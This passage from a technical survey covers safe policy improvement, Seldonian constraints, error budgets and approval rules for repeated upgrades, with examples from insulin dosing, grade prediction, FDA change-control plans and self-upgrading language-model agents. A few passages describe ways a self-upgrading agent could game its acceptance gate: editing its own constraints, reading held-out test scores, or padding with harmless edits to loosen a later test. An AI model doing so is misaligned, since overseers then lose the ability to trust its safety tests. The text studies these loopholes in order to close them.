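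The experiments compared the method with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement, one using capped values and the other a t-test, and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimated performance. The data were synthetic, with 200 to 5,000 patients and five characteristics per patient. A mistake meant installing a policy worse than the baseline, and an improvement meant installing a better one.

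| Patients in the data | Improvement rate | Mistake rate of the abstaining method |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | The simpler method did better than the others | At most 5% |
| 1,000 or more | The abstaining method had the highest rate | At most 5% |

With 1,000 patients or more, the abstaining method improved on the baseline more often than either version of high-confidence policy improvement, and its accepted policies had the largest average gain. Its mistake rate stayed comparable to theirs as the noise increased. These results support making selective changes when there is a moderate amount of data. The lower bound is still approximate, because it again assumes that the average is normally distributed.

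The experiments also avoided the problem of long runs, because each patient received only one decision. Each option had a probability of at least 0.1 in the data, so no weight could exceed 10. Over 21 such decisions, the largest possible weight would be $10^{21}$. Abstention might help there too, because the ratio is 1 wherever the candidate copies the baseline's probabilities. If a candidate changed only three of the 21 decisions, the weight could not exceed 1,000.

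## Adding requirements that an average can hide

The tests in the previous section certify a single number, the candidate's expected return. Suppose a clinic gives each day of insulin treatment a return of 0.8 if glucose stays in range, 0.5 if it runs high and 0.2 if it falls dangerously low. Over 100 days, two controllers might do as follows:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Days in range | 60 | 75 |
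| Days too high | 38 | 20 |
| Days dangerously low | 2 | 5 |
| Average return | 0.674 | 0.710 |

With enough data, the candidate will pass any test of the average, even though it makes dangerous lows two and a half times as common. The clinic could penalize lows more heavily, but the candidate would still have the higher average unless a low day scored below −1. Calculating that threshold requires the frequencies in the table, which nobody knows for a new candidate.

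### Constraints with their own guarantees

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user state such requirements separately from the return. They call the resulting methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For each kind of undesirable behaviour, the user supplies a function $g_i$, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and an error probability $\delta_i$. An algorithm $a$ that receives data $D$ and returns the solution $a(D)$ must then satisfy

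$$P\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

The clinic could define $g$ as the candidate's rate of low days minus the incumbent's. In the example above, $g$ is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so installing that candidate would violate the constraint. Safe policy improvement is the special case in which the only undesirable behaviour is a loss of expected return.

As with safe policy improvement, the probability applies to the algorithm's output over the data sets it could receive, not to each action of the solution it returns. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that may miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours, which means it could satisfy the constraint and still miss one in a thousand. *AI Safety*, a University of Massachusetts website about the framework, argues that an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

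If the algorithm cannot meet the constraints, it returns "no solution found", as before.

### Candidate selection and the safety test

The simplest Seldonian algorithm splits the data in the same way as high-confidence policy improvement. Its safety test computes an upper bound on each $g_i$ and accepts the candidate only if

$$\bar g_i + \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}}\, t_{1-\delta_i} \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

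where $\bar g_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and standard deviation of $m$ separate estimates of $g_i$, and $t_{1-\delta_i}$ is the multiplier from Student's t-test. With an average of −0.02, a standard deviation of 0.3, 800 estimates and $\delta_i = 0.05$, the upper bound is −0.02 + 0.0175 = −0.0025, and the candidate passes.

Candidate selection again considers only solutions that it predicts will pass the test. When return and safety conflict, this search favours candidates that only just satisfy the constraint on the first part of the data, often by luck, and they tend to fail the test. UMass' tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* therefore doubles the margin during the search, which it calls a "hack". In the example, the search would consider only candidates with an average of −0.035 or lower.

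An algorithm that uses the t-test is only quasi-Seldonian, the counterpart of "semi-safe" in the previous section. A strictly Seldonian algorithm needs a bound such as Hoeffding's inequality.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that another algorithm trained. The safety test alone can still accept or reject such a solution, provided that nobody used the test data to produce it, but the test cannot modify it.

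### Predicting students' grades

The first of the two main experiments concerned single predictions instead of sequences of actions. Thomas and colleagues used 43,303 Brazilian students' scores on nine entrance exams to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a 0–4 scale. They measured how far predictions exceeded actual grades on average, separately for women and men. The constraint required these two average errors to be within 0.05 of each other, with 95% confidence.

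| Method | Women's average error minus men's |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty of weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty of weight 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, no penalty | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, penalty of weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, penalty of weight 1 | 0.01 |

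The three standard methods predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men. The quasi-Seldonian versions stayed within the limit but had a slightly larger squared error. An ordinary penalty also worked at a weight of 1 but did almost nothing at 0.1, and a user would have had no obvious way to choose the weight.

These results barely test the 95% confidence, because the researchers trained each method on all students but one, once for every student, so the 43,303 training sets were nearly identical. In a more informative second test, the methods predicted whether a student's grade would exceed 3.0. The researchers used 250 random training sets of each size and enforced five definitions of fairness in turn. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms violated the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Two existing fairness methods often violated it on small training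 sets, even for definitions they were designed to enforce. With little data, the Seldonian algorithms were sometimes less accurate and often returned no solution.

More data does not remove the loss of accuracy if the constraint conflicts with the objective. In a synthetic example by Thomas and colleagues, two equally large groups of job applicants have average aptitudes of 1 and −1. Each applicant's résumé score equals aptitude plus noise, and both the noise and the aptitudes within each group have a variance of 1. The most accurate straight-line prediction of aptitude is two thirds of the résumé score, which underrates the first group by 0.33 on average and overrates the second by 0.33. Reducing the difference between the groups' average errors from 0.67 to 0.1 requires a slope of at least 0.95, which raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91.

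In the same example, the algorithm needed data from about 10,000 applicants to find a solution more than half the time with the t-test, and about 300,000 with Hoeffding's inequality.

### Adjusting insulin doses

The second main experiment tuned CR and CF, the two settings of the dosing formula introduced at the start. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials. A simulated adult ate three meals a day, of random size and at random times. Each day the controller drew new settings at random from a range a physician might choose, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15.

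Each of 27 candidates restricted the draw to a different quarter of that range. The random draw happened once a day instead of at every dose, so the estimate didn't require a long product of ratios. The algorithm could estimate a candidate's performance from the logged days whose settings fell inside that candidate's quarter, and it used an approximate model of the patient to reduce noise. The return penalized deviations from the target glucose level, twice as heavily below it as above. The constraint required that the penalty for low glucose not increase, with $\delta = 0.05$.

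In 200 trials with each amount of data, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low glucose more common. It first changed the settings with a month of data, did so frequently with about 75 days, and always did so with about 180 days. Without the constraint, the same algorithm always proposed a change. With little data, its changes often made low glucose more common, although its return also penalized low glucose. The unconstrained algorithm also needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its proposals were safe, so the constraint delayed useful upgrades very little.

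The wording of a constraint affects how much data the algorithm needs. When the researchers limited time below 70 mg/dL instead of the original penalty, the algorithm needed more data, probably because a typical day contains few minutes below that level. The original penalty also counts smaller dips, so each day provides more information.

### Protecting several returns separately

In many tasks the user cares about several returns, such as a patient's survival and the side effects of treatment. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, protect each of them. If $J_k$ is a policy's performance on the $k$-th return, they require

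$$P\big(J_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_k(\pi_{\text{baseline}}) > -\zeta \ \text{ for every } k \mid D\big) > 1 - \delta$$

The user also gives each return a weight, and the algorithm maximizes the weighted sum among policies that meet the requirement. A badly chosen weight may then cause the algorithm to miss a possible improvement, but it should not make any return much worse.

The method keeps Soft-SPIBB's limit on policy changes and also requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each return in every state, as estimated with the model. Satija and colleagues apply Soft-SPIBB's first safety proof to each return separately. Their result is presumably affected by the error in that proof, which Scholl and colleagues corrected a year later.

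A constraint on the weighted sum would be much weaker, because a large gain in one return can offset a loss in another. For example, in the paper's experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the researchers used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients to build a model with 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The first return is 100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise. The second subtracts 10 for each treatment that appears fewer than ten times in the training data for the patient's state.

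| Policy | Estimated survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Maximizes survival, no protection | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Maximizes survival, both returns protected | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Maximizes the equally weighted sum, both returns protected | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The unprotected policy gains 32.9 in survival and loses 14.1 on rare treatments. With equal weights, the sum rises by 18.8, so the policy would satisfy a constraint on the sum even though the penalty for rare treatments doubles. The survival estimate of 97.7 is doubtful because it relies on treatments that rarely appear in the records. Clinicians usually give no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states, but the unprotected policy recommends them in 562 of those 722.

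The third row is puzzling because, with the same protection, maximizing survival alone should achieve at least as much survival as maximizing the sum, but it achieved 20 points less. This is probably because the researchers tuned the budget separately for each set of weights and needed a very tight one here to keep rare treatments from increasing. They also set the error probability to 1 in this experiment, so the protected policies have no formal guarantee.

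A test on 100 random grids did use a meaningful error probability of 10%. In each grid, the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into pits. Maximizing the weighted sum without protection often made one of the two returns worse, however much data the learner had. With a suitably small budget, the protected method made one of them worse in fewer than 10% of cases.

### Many constraints at once

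The Seldonian definition gives each constraint its own error probability. A clinic with ten constraints may instead want at most a 5% chance that an accepted controller violates any of them. In a version of their method based on high-confidence policy improvement, Satija and colleagues divide the total error probability $\delta$ equally among the returns. With ten constraints, each test is run at an error probability of 0.5%, and certifying the same margin takes about 2.5 times as much data as it would at 5%. With 100 constraints, it takes four times as much as at 5%.

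This division is unnecessary if the algorithm tests a single candidate on fresh data. To be accepted, a candidate that violates a constraint must pass every test, including the one for that constraint. If each test has a 5% error probability, this happens at most 5% of the time, however many constraints there are.

The algorithm does have to divide $\delta$ when it tests several candidates on the same data. In the insulin experiment it divided 5% by 28, to cover the 27 candidates and the incumbent. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) does the same for agents that work with unfamiliar teammates, such as a warehouse robot among machines it does not control. The user supplies constraints, for example on collisions, and the algorithm tests several ready-made policies, each with an equal share of $\delta$. The test assumes that the teammates'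 behaviour in a given situation does not depend on the robot's policy. If the other machines learn to slow down near a faster robot, the old logs no longer describe them.

Extra constraints cause more rejections even if $\delta$ isn't divided among them. If a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes ten tests 35% of the time. In the grid experiments, Satija and colleagues increased the number of returns by adding more kinds of pit. Beyond 17 returns, both of their methods became so conservative that keeping the baseline was usually the best choice. In theory, the extra returns barely increase the SPIBB version's error limits, which come from a single shared model. The more likely cause is that few changes improve one return without appearing to harm any of 16 others.

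### Who writes the constraints, and what they leave out

Thomas and colleagues divide the work between the algorithm's designer and its user. The designer must ensure that the algorithm respects whatever constraints it receives, and the user decides what counts as undesirable through an interface. In the grade example, UMass describes a user typing a formula that limits the difference between how often the classifier underrates good male students and how often it underrates good female students. For insulin, the user only marks the logged days on which something bad happened and doesn't need to know which settings cause it. They also argue that a non-statistician can choose a limit of 0.05 grade points, whereas the right penalty weight depends on the data.

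The interface makes constraints easier to state and enforce, but deciding what to constrain is still difficult. Thomas and colleagues ask whether slightly more time at mildly low glucose is acceptable in return for much less time at high glucose, and leave the answer to medical experts. If an agent upgrades itself, someone else also has to control the constraints, because an agent that can edit $g_i$ can weaken the test until its candidate passes. The theorem will still hold, but only for the weakened constraint.

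Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. In a mild example from their insulin experiment, the constraint covered only low glucose, and the accepted upgrades increased the time the patient spent with high glucose. When they constrained high glucose instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial, because each of the 27 candidates either increased high glucose or lowered the return. This trade-off was not inevitable, since upgrades from a worse initial range of settings reduced both high and low glucose.

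The t-test can also miss a listed harm that never occurs in the log. All estimates of $g$ are then zero and have no spread, so the t-test gives an upper bound of exactly zero and the candidate passes. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error because its margin does not depend on the observed spread.

The step limits described earlier provide some protection against harms that nobody has listed. Suppose the total variation between the new policy and the incumbent is at most 0.001 in every state. With shared random draws, the two versions then behave identically for a week of 21 doses with probability at least 97.9%, so no event, listed or not, can become more common by more than 2.1 percentage points per week. A serious harm that used to occur in one week out of 100 could still become about three times as common.

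## Keeping the guarantee over a long run of upgrades

A limit that looks tight for one upgrade can be loose after twenty. The step limit of 0.001 in total variation kept any event from becoming more than 2.1 percentage points more common in a week. After twenty upgrades, the policy may be 0.02 from the original, which raises that bound to about 35 points.

Acceptance tests weaken in the same way. Each test errs with probability up to $\delta$, and these probabilities add up. Each test may also allow a loss of $\zeta$, and these losses add up even if no test errs.

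### The chance of ever accepting a bad policy

For the incremental version of high-confidence policy improvement, the 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds at no more than $\min\{1, 2\delta\}$, a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected it to

$$\min\{1,\, k\delta\}$$

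and thanked a reader, Dohyun P. Kim, for pointing out the mistake. The correct formula had already appeared in Thomas's dissertation. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 20 rounds, the wrong formula gives 10% and the right one gives 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

The corrected formula follows from Boole's inequality, also called the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and equals the sum only if the events never coincide. Suppose all twenty candidates are bad and each test has a 5% chance of error. The chance that a run contains at least one error is then 100% if no two errors ever fall in the same run, 64% if errors are independent, as calculated earlier, and 5% if they always occur together.

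Thomas adds that the bound may not be tight, and that nobody had shown whether the smaller value $1-(1-\delta)^k$ holds, because the rounds share data. It does hold if every round uses fresh data. Each test then avoids an error with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever happened earlier, so all $k$ tests avoid errors with probability at least $(1-\delta)^k$. But with $\delta = 0.05$, even this smaller bound on the chance of at least one error reaches 99.4% after 100 rounds, so it gives little assurance over a long run of upgrades.

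### An error budget

The remedy is to fix the total error probability $\delta$ in advance and give each test a share of it. One suitable series of shares is

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

When we add the shares, the $-1/(k+1)$ in each round cancels the $1/(k+1)$ in the next. The first $K$ shares therefore sum to $\delta\,(1 - 1/(K+1))$, which is below $\delta$ for every $K$.

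Let $E_k$ be the event that the $k$-th test accepts a candidate that violates its requirement. Then

$$P(E_1 \text{ or } E_2 \text{ or } \dots) \;\le\; \sum_k P(E_k) \;\le\; \sum_k \delta_k \;=\; \delta$$

The first inequality is the union bound. The second holds if each test's error probability stays within its share, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The proof doesn't need independent errors or a known number of rounds, and it lets the proposer learn from earlier decisions. If each test compares the candidate with the incumbent at zero tolerance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ performance never falls during the series.

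Other series work too, provided that they add up to no more than $\delta$. Here are three ways to divide a total of 0.05:

| Round | Equal shares for 20 rounds | $\delta/(k(k+1))$ | $\delta/2^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.00012 | 0.00000005 |
| 21 | Nothing left | 0.00011 | 0.00000002 |

Equal shares are best for the twentieth test, but the user must fix the number of rounds beforehand. Halving the share each time soon leaves almost nothing. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) still uses halving in an algorithm that trains a coordinator to decide which language-model agents to call and what each may read. The algorithm stops at the first round in which no candidate passes, so it may never reach the very small shares.

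A rejected candidate uses up its share of the error budget just as an accepted one does. An agent that submits nineteen careless edits faces a much stricter test for the twentieth, so it does better to screen its ideas on its own data first. The test is stricter because a smaller share requires more evidence for the same gain, which is the method's main drawback. The statistical Gödel machine of Wu and colleagues also works from a single error budget.

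### Data that the proposer could not have fitted

As with a single test, the $k$-th test stays within its share of the allowed error probability only if its data had no influence on the candidate. Splitting the log ensures this in the first round, but by the tenth the agent may have seen nine sets of scores from the same test set and kept changes that scored well on it by chance.

Fresh data solve the problem. Liu and Xiong finalize their candidates before collecting new runs of the current policy to test them. Old runs may still help to train later candidates, but are not used to certify them.

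*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) measures the bias caused by reusing a validation set while a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt. The prompt was used for six kinds of task, and over 100 rounds the experiment kept any edit that scored higher on the same small validation set. With ten items per kind of task, the final prompt's gain looked 6.8 percentage points larger on that set than on separate test items. When the editing model couldn't see the validation items, the gain still looked 4.6 points too large, so choosing among many prompts on the same few items is enough to inflate the measured gain. With 40 items per kind of task, the bias was about one point either way, too small to distinguish from zero.

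A test set can serve many rounds if the proposer learns nothing from it except whether each candidate passed. Suppose there are $T$ rounds and at most $k_{\max}$ acceptances. Apart from the proposer's own random choices, the list of rounds that ended in acceptance then determines the whole run, and there are at most $(T+1)^{k_{\max}}$ such lists. Hamm and Zhang apply the union bound to all of them. With $K$ categories of task, $m$ versions scored per round and $n$ test items per category, every estimated score lies within

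$$\sqrt{\frac{k_{\max}\ln(T+1) + \ln(2KmT/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100 rounds, 10 acceptances, 6 categories, 2 versions and $\delta = 0.05$, the two terms in the numerator are 46.2 and 10.8. Fresh items in every round would remove the first term. An accuracy of 0.05 therefore takes about 11,400 reused items per category, or 100 fresh sets of about 2,160 each, 216,000 in all. The saving depends on secrecy. An agent that can read its test scores in a log file breaks the condition, and the formula no longer applies.

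Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, also reuse a pool of validation tasks but correct for it inside the test. In their main experiments, a candidate may score up to 10 points below the incumbent. The correction cuts this allowance to 8 points on a task that the gate is certain to have used before. On one question-answering benchmark, 23% of accepted updates failed to improve the agent without the correction, and none did with the correction at three times its usual strength. The guarantee holds only if reuse inflates scores by no more than the correction, and the paper gives no way to find the right size from data.

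### Losses that every test permits

Now suppose the tests never err. The dosing controller starts at a performance of 0.70, and the tolerance is 0.01. A candidate at 0.69 passes and becomes the incumbent, so a candidate at 0.68 passes next. After twenty upgrades the controller is at 0.50. Each loss of one point was within the rules, and together they cost 20 points. An error budget cannot prevent this, because there were no errors. Over $K$ upgrades, testing against the incumbent guarantees only

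$$J(\pi_K) \ge J(\pi_0) - K\zeta$$

A proposer could follow such a path without malice, for instance if it looks for versions that are simpler or use fewer resources, and the test checks only that performance is roughly maintained. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial shows that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each trial compares the new drug with the latest approved one, approved drugs can gradually become less effective.

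Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether automatic approval of software updates would have the same effect. They simulated a manufacturer that proposes a new version of a diagnostic program in every round. The program has a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if neither falls by more than 5 points and at least one rises. They tested six approval rules, repeating each simulation 50 times. The table shows the final specificity in two of the simulations; the final sensitivity was almost the same.

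| Rule | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Approve everything | Becomes useless | 0.712 |
| Test against the current version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Test against the original version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Test against every approved version, limit the number of bad approvals | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Test against every approved version, limit bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 0.782 | 0.799 |

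In the first simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Any single update was acceptable, but every pair lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under the rule of testing each proposal against the current version, about nine updates were approved over 200 rounds, and both measures fell by about 7 points.

Comparing against the original version is safer there, but it did badly in the second simulation, where the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Once the program had risen well above its starting level, almost any version could pass a test against the original. This rule approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds. In its worst 15-round window, it approved an average of 6.3 bad updates, meaning versions that were unacceptable compared with at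 least one version approved earlier.

The last two rules made no bad approvals in either simulation. When most proposals were good, these rules reached nearly the same level as the laxer ones but took longer. Their guarantee covers only a moving window of 15 rounds, so it is weaker than a limit on errors over the whole series. The first of the two allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window, or about 2.7 over 200 rounds. With an unlimited window, the rule would use up its allowed error probability and never regain any. Feng and colleagues conclude that no fully automatic rule of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and that an automatic rule handle the updates in between. All of this assumes that the patient population stays the same.

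### Choosing what to compare with

Hamm and Zhang call the point of comparison the anchor. Their rule accepts a candidate if its average score beats the incumbent's by a set margin and no category of task scores more than the tolerance below its anchor. Suppose a category began at 0.60, later reached 0.75 and now stands at 0.72, with a tolerance of 0.05:

| Anchor | Score it refers to | Lowest score the rule accepts |
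|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Start | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Record (the best level so far) | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The incumbent anchor looks stricter than the start anchor in this round, but it can fall with each upgrade. If the rule accepts a candidate at 0.67, the next limit is 0.62. If each later candidate scores exactly at the limit, the limit then drops to 0.57 and 0.52. The start anchor never moves, and the record anchor only moves up.

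A fixed anchor bounds the total loss. Let $e$ be the largest error in any estimated score. In each category, the true starting score is at most $e$ above its estimate, an accepted version's estimate is at most $\zeta$ below the starting estimate, and that version's true score is at most $e$ below its own estimate. No category's true score can therefore fall more than $\zeta + 2e$ below its starting value. With a tolerance $\zeta$ of 0.05 and an error $e$ of 0.02, the limit is 0.09 after any number of upgrades. The record anchor gives the same limit relative to the best level reached.

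With the incumbent anchor, a category can lose most of its score while the average rises. Suppose there are two categories, a tolerance of 0.05, a margin of 0.005 and perfect measurement. Each edit lowers the first category's score by 0.05 and raises the second's by 0.06, so the average gains 0.005 and the edit passes. A scale from 0 to 1 has room for sixteen such edits, which together raise the average by 0.08 and lower the first category's score by 0.80.

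The average itself does not need a fixed anchor if the margin exceeds the estimation error, because every accepted edit is then a real gain. Without a margin, noise determines which edits are accepted. In an experiment that started from an already strong prompt, 54 of 120 accepted edits brought no gain, and the average fell by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs. A margin of one standard error, far smaller than the proof requires, prevented falls of that size in all 10 runs.

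Hamm and Zhang compared the anchors in simulated runs of 300 rounds with six categories, in which edits that helped some categories often hurt others. They counted a category as lost if it ever fell more than 20 points below its starting level. Under the strongest conflict, a category was lost in 20–58% of runs with the incumbent anchor, depending on the problem, and in fewer than 1% with the start and record anchors. However, with the start anchor, some category fell more than 20 points below its best level in up to 66% of runs. This happened in at most 2% of runs with the record anchor, but that anchor accepted fewer edits and produced the smallest gains.

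They also ran the loop with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which edited a prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem over 50 rounds. Under the two rules that checked only the average score, 13 of 30 runs lost a category at some point, compared with none of the 30 runs that used the start or record anchor. In one run, an accepted edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08. Later edits repaired the damage in all 13 runs, so checking only the final prompts would have missed every loss. If an agent stays in use while it upgrades itself, its users are exposed to those intermediate versions.

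This comparison shows the value of checking each category, but it doesn't show that a fixed anchor is better than a moving one, because the incumbent anchor also lost no category in its 15 runs. Those runs had only about four accepted edits each, too few for losses to accumulate, so the evidence against the incumbent anchor comes from the chain of sixteen edits and the simulations. The protection reduced the average gain in score from 0.44, when the rule kept every edit that looked better, to 0.37 with the start anchor and 0.34 with the record anchor.

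### How medical regulators treat repeated updates

Since December 2022, U.S. law has allowed a manufacturer to change a medical device without a new submission if the change follows a plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already authorized. In its current guidance for software that contains an AI model, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, the method for testing them and their likely impact. This is a reissue of guidance from December 2024.

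In the December 2024 text, FDA recommends comparing each newly modified device with both the original version and the last modified version. This combines the start anchor with the incumbent anchor and would catch the decline in the first simulation by Feng and colleagues, but it might not preserve later gains. If a device improves from 0.70 to 0.80 and then slips back 0.01 at a time, each version can pass both comparisons until performance is back near 0.70.

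FDA also recommends keeping test data separate from development data, describing the cumulative impact of all the changes, and including only a limited number of specific changes in a plan, which keeps the series short. A change that fails its criteria for reasons connected with the plan should not go ahead. The recommendations on performance evaluation include statistical tests of each planned change but no total error probability for the whole series. A manufacturer could therefore follow them, test each of twenty changes at the 5% level, and run as high a risk of a wrong approval as in the twenty rounds above.

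The law has its own start anchor. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, only the version that FDA cleared or approved before the plan's changes may serve as a predicate, so a device that has drifted under its plan cannot become the standard for the next one. The anchor can still move later, because FDA says the modified device becomes an eligible predicate once a further submission has cleared it. The agency does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, but it does need to understand the device's current performance. Bio-creep could in principle continue from one submission to the next, but much more slowly than from one update to the next.

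*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a non-binding document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), similarly recommends that changed software continue to meet the performance requirements of the previously authorized version. It also recommends that manufacturers plan, where applicable, to test the software after each change and to test the changes in aggregate.

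### Limiting the share of bad upgrades

An error budget limits the chance of even one bad acceptance. Gao and colleagues propose a less demanding target, the false evolution rate:

$$\text{FER} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of bad upgrades accepted}}{\text{number of upgrades accepted}}\right]$$

The fraction counts as zero if the agent accepts nothing. An upgrade is bad if it performs worse than the incumbent by at least the tolerance. A user who sets a limit of $q = 0.30$ allows up to 30% of the installed upgrades, on average, to be bad.

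This target allows looser tests as good upgrades accumulate. Let $R$ be the number of upgrades accepted so far. In round $t$ the gate takes an amount $c_t$ from the budget $q$ and runs the test at an error probability of

$$\delta_t = c_t\,(R+1)$$

up to a fixed maximum. If this test accepts a bad candidate, the final number of acceptances will be at least $R+1$, so the mistake adds at most $1/(R+1)$ to the share of bad upgrades. It happens with probability at most $\delta_t$, which makes its expected contribution at most $c_t$. All the amounts together come to no more than $q$, and so does the false evolution rate.

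With $q = 0.30$ spread evenly over 30 rounds, each $c_t$ is 0.01. The first test has an error probability of 1%. After four acceptances, this rises to 5%, whereas under an error budget of the same size each test would stay at 1%. The method, called TRUST, also lets a language model assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the model judges poorly, because the gate fixes the amounts before it receives the validation results.

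Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on an agent that edits its own prompts, memory and workflow around an unchanged language model. They used two models and three benchmarks (two for question answering and one for programming), with 30 rounds, five repetitions and a pool of 200 validation tasks. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

| Acceptance rule | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that brought no improvement |
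|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| Limit the error probability of each test separately | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Limit the chance of any bad acceptance (Wu and colleagues, Bernstein test) | 0 | None accepted |
| Limit the chance of any bad acceptance (Wu and colleagues, Hoeffding test) | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two gates that limit the chance of accepting even one bad update together installed only three updates across all runs. TRUST gained the most, and its largest drop from an earlier level averaged 0.05 points, versus 5 points for the rule that accepted any higher score.

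It is less clear that TRUST's gain came from the new target. TRUST required evidence only that a candidate was less than 10 points worse than the incumbent, while the gates of Wu and colleagues require evidence of a real gain, which is much harder to get from 200 tasks. The rule that limits error in each test separately gives no guarantee for the series, but it came within 2.5 points of TRUST's gain with fewer useless updates. Thirty rounds may be too few for its errors to accumulate.

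The 10-point tolerance is also relative to the incumbent, so a series of 9-point losses would leave the false evolution rate at zero. This did not happen in the experiments, where the falls were tiny, but the theorem does not exclude it. Requiring each candidate to also pass a comparison with the starting version or the best version so far would close this gap in the guarantee.

Feng and colleagues had noticed another weakness in targets of this type. A manufacturer can inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good versions. Their own ratio therefore divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of proven improvements. TRUST counts every acceptance, so a self-upgrading agent could submit nine harmless edits, such as changes of wording, and the tenth could then face a test that errs with probability up to 10%. If the tenth upgrade were disastrous,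 the share of bad upgrades would still be only one in ten.

Limiting the share of accepted upgrades that are bad suits an agent that makes many small upgrades that later ones can reverse, such as prompt edits whose mistakes cause a few wrong answers. When upgrades are few, hard to undo or dangerous, such as new insulin settings, it is better to limit the chance of accepting any bad one. This stricter limit also seems right for any change to the proposer or the gate, since accepting one bad change there could corrupt every later decision. An agent could keep a separate error budget for those changes and apply the looser limit to the rest.

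## What the guarantee costs in evidence and speed

A guarantee can slow a self-upgrading agent in three ways. The agent may need more upgrades to make the same progress, each upgrade may need more trials before it passes, and some good upgrades may never pass. These slowdowns have different causes, and some are avoidable.

### More upgrades for the same progress

Conservative policy iteration, which blends a little of each candidate into the incumbent, improves the policy at every step, but the steps are very small. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, compared it with ordinary approximate policy iteration, which switches completely to the greedy policy in every round. Let $\epsilon$ be the error of the greedy step, which is how far the chosen policy's one-step gain falls short of the best possible, averaged over states. Ignoring constants and the discount factor, the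 ordinary method reaches its final guarantee in $\log(1/\epsilon)$ rounds, and the conservative method reaches its own in $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the ordinary method takes about 5 rounds and the conservative method about 10,000.

Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, gives the constants. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the numbers of rounds are

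$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{conservative: at most } \frac{72\gamma}{\epsilon^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, they come to 93 and 684,000. The larger number is an upper limit because it assumes that every step gains only the minimum the theorem guarantees, about 0.0000015, until performance reaches its maximum.

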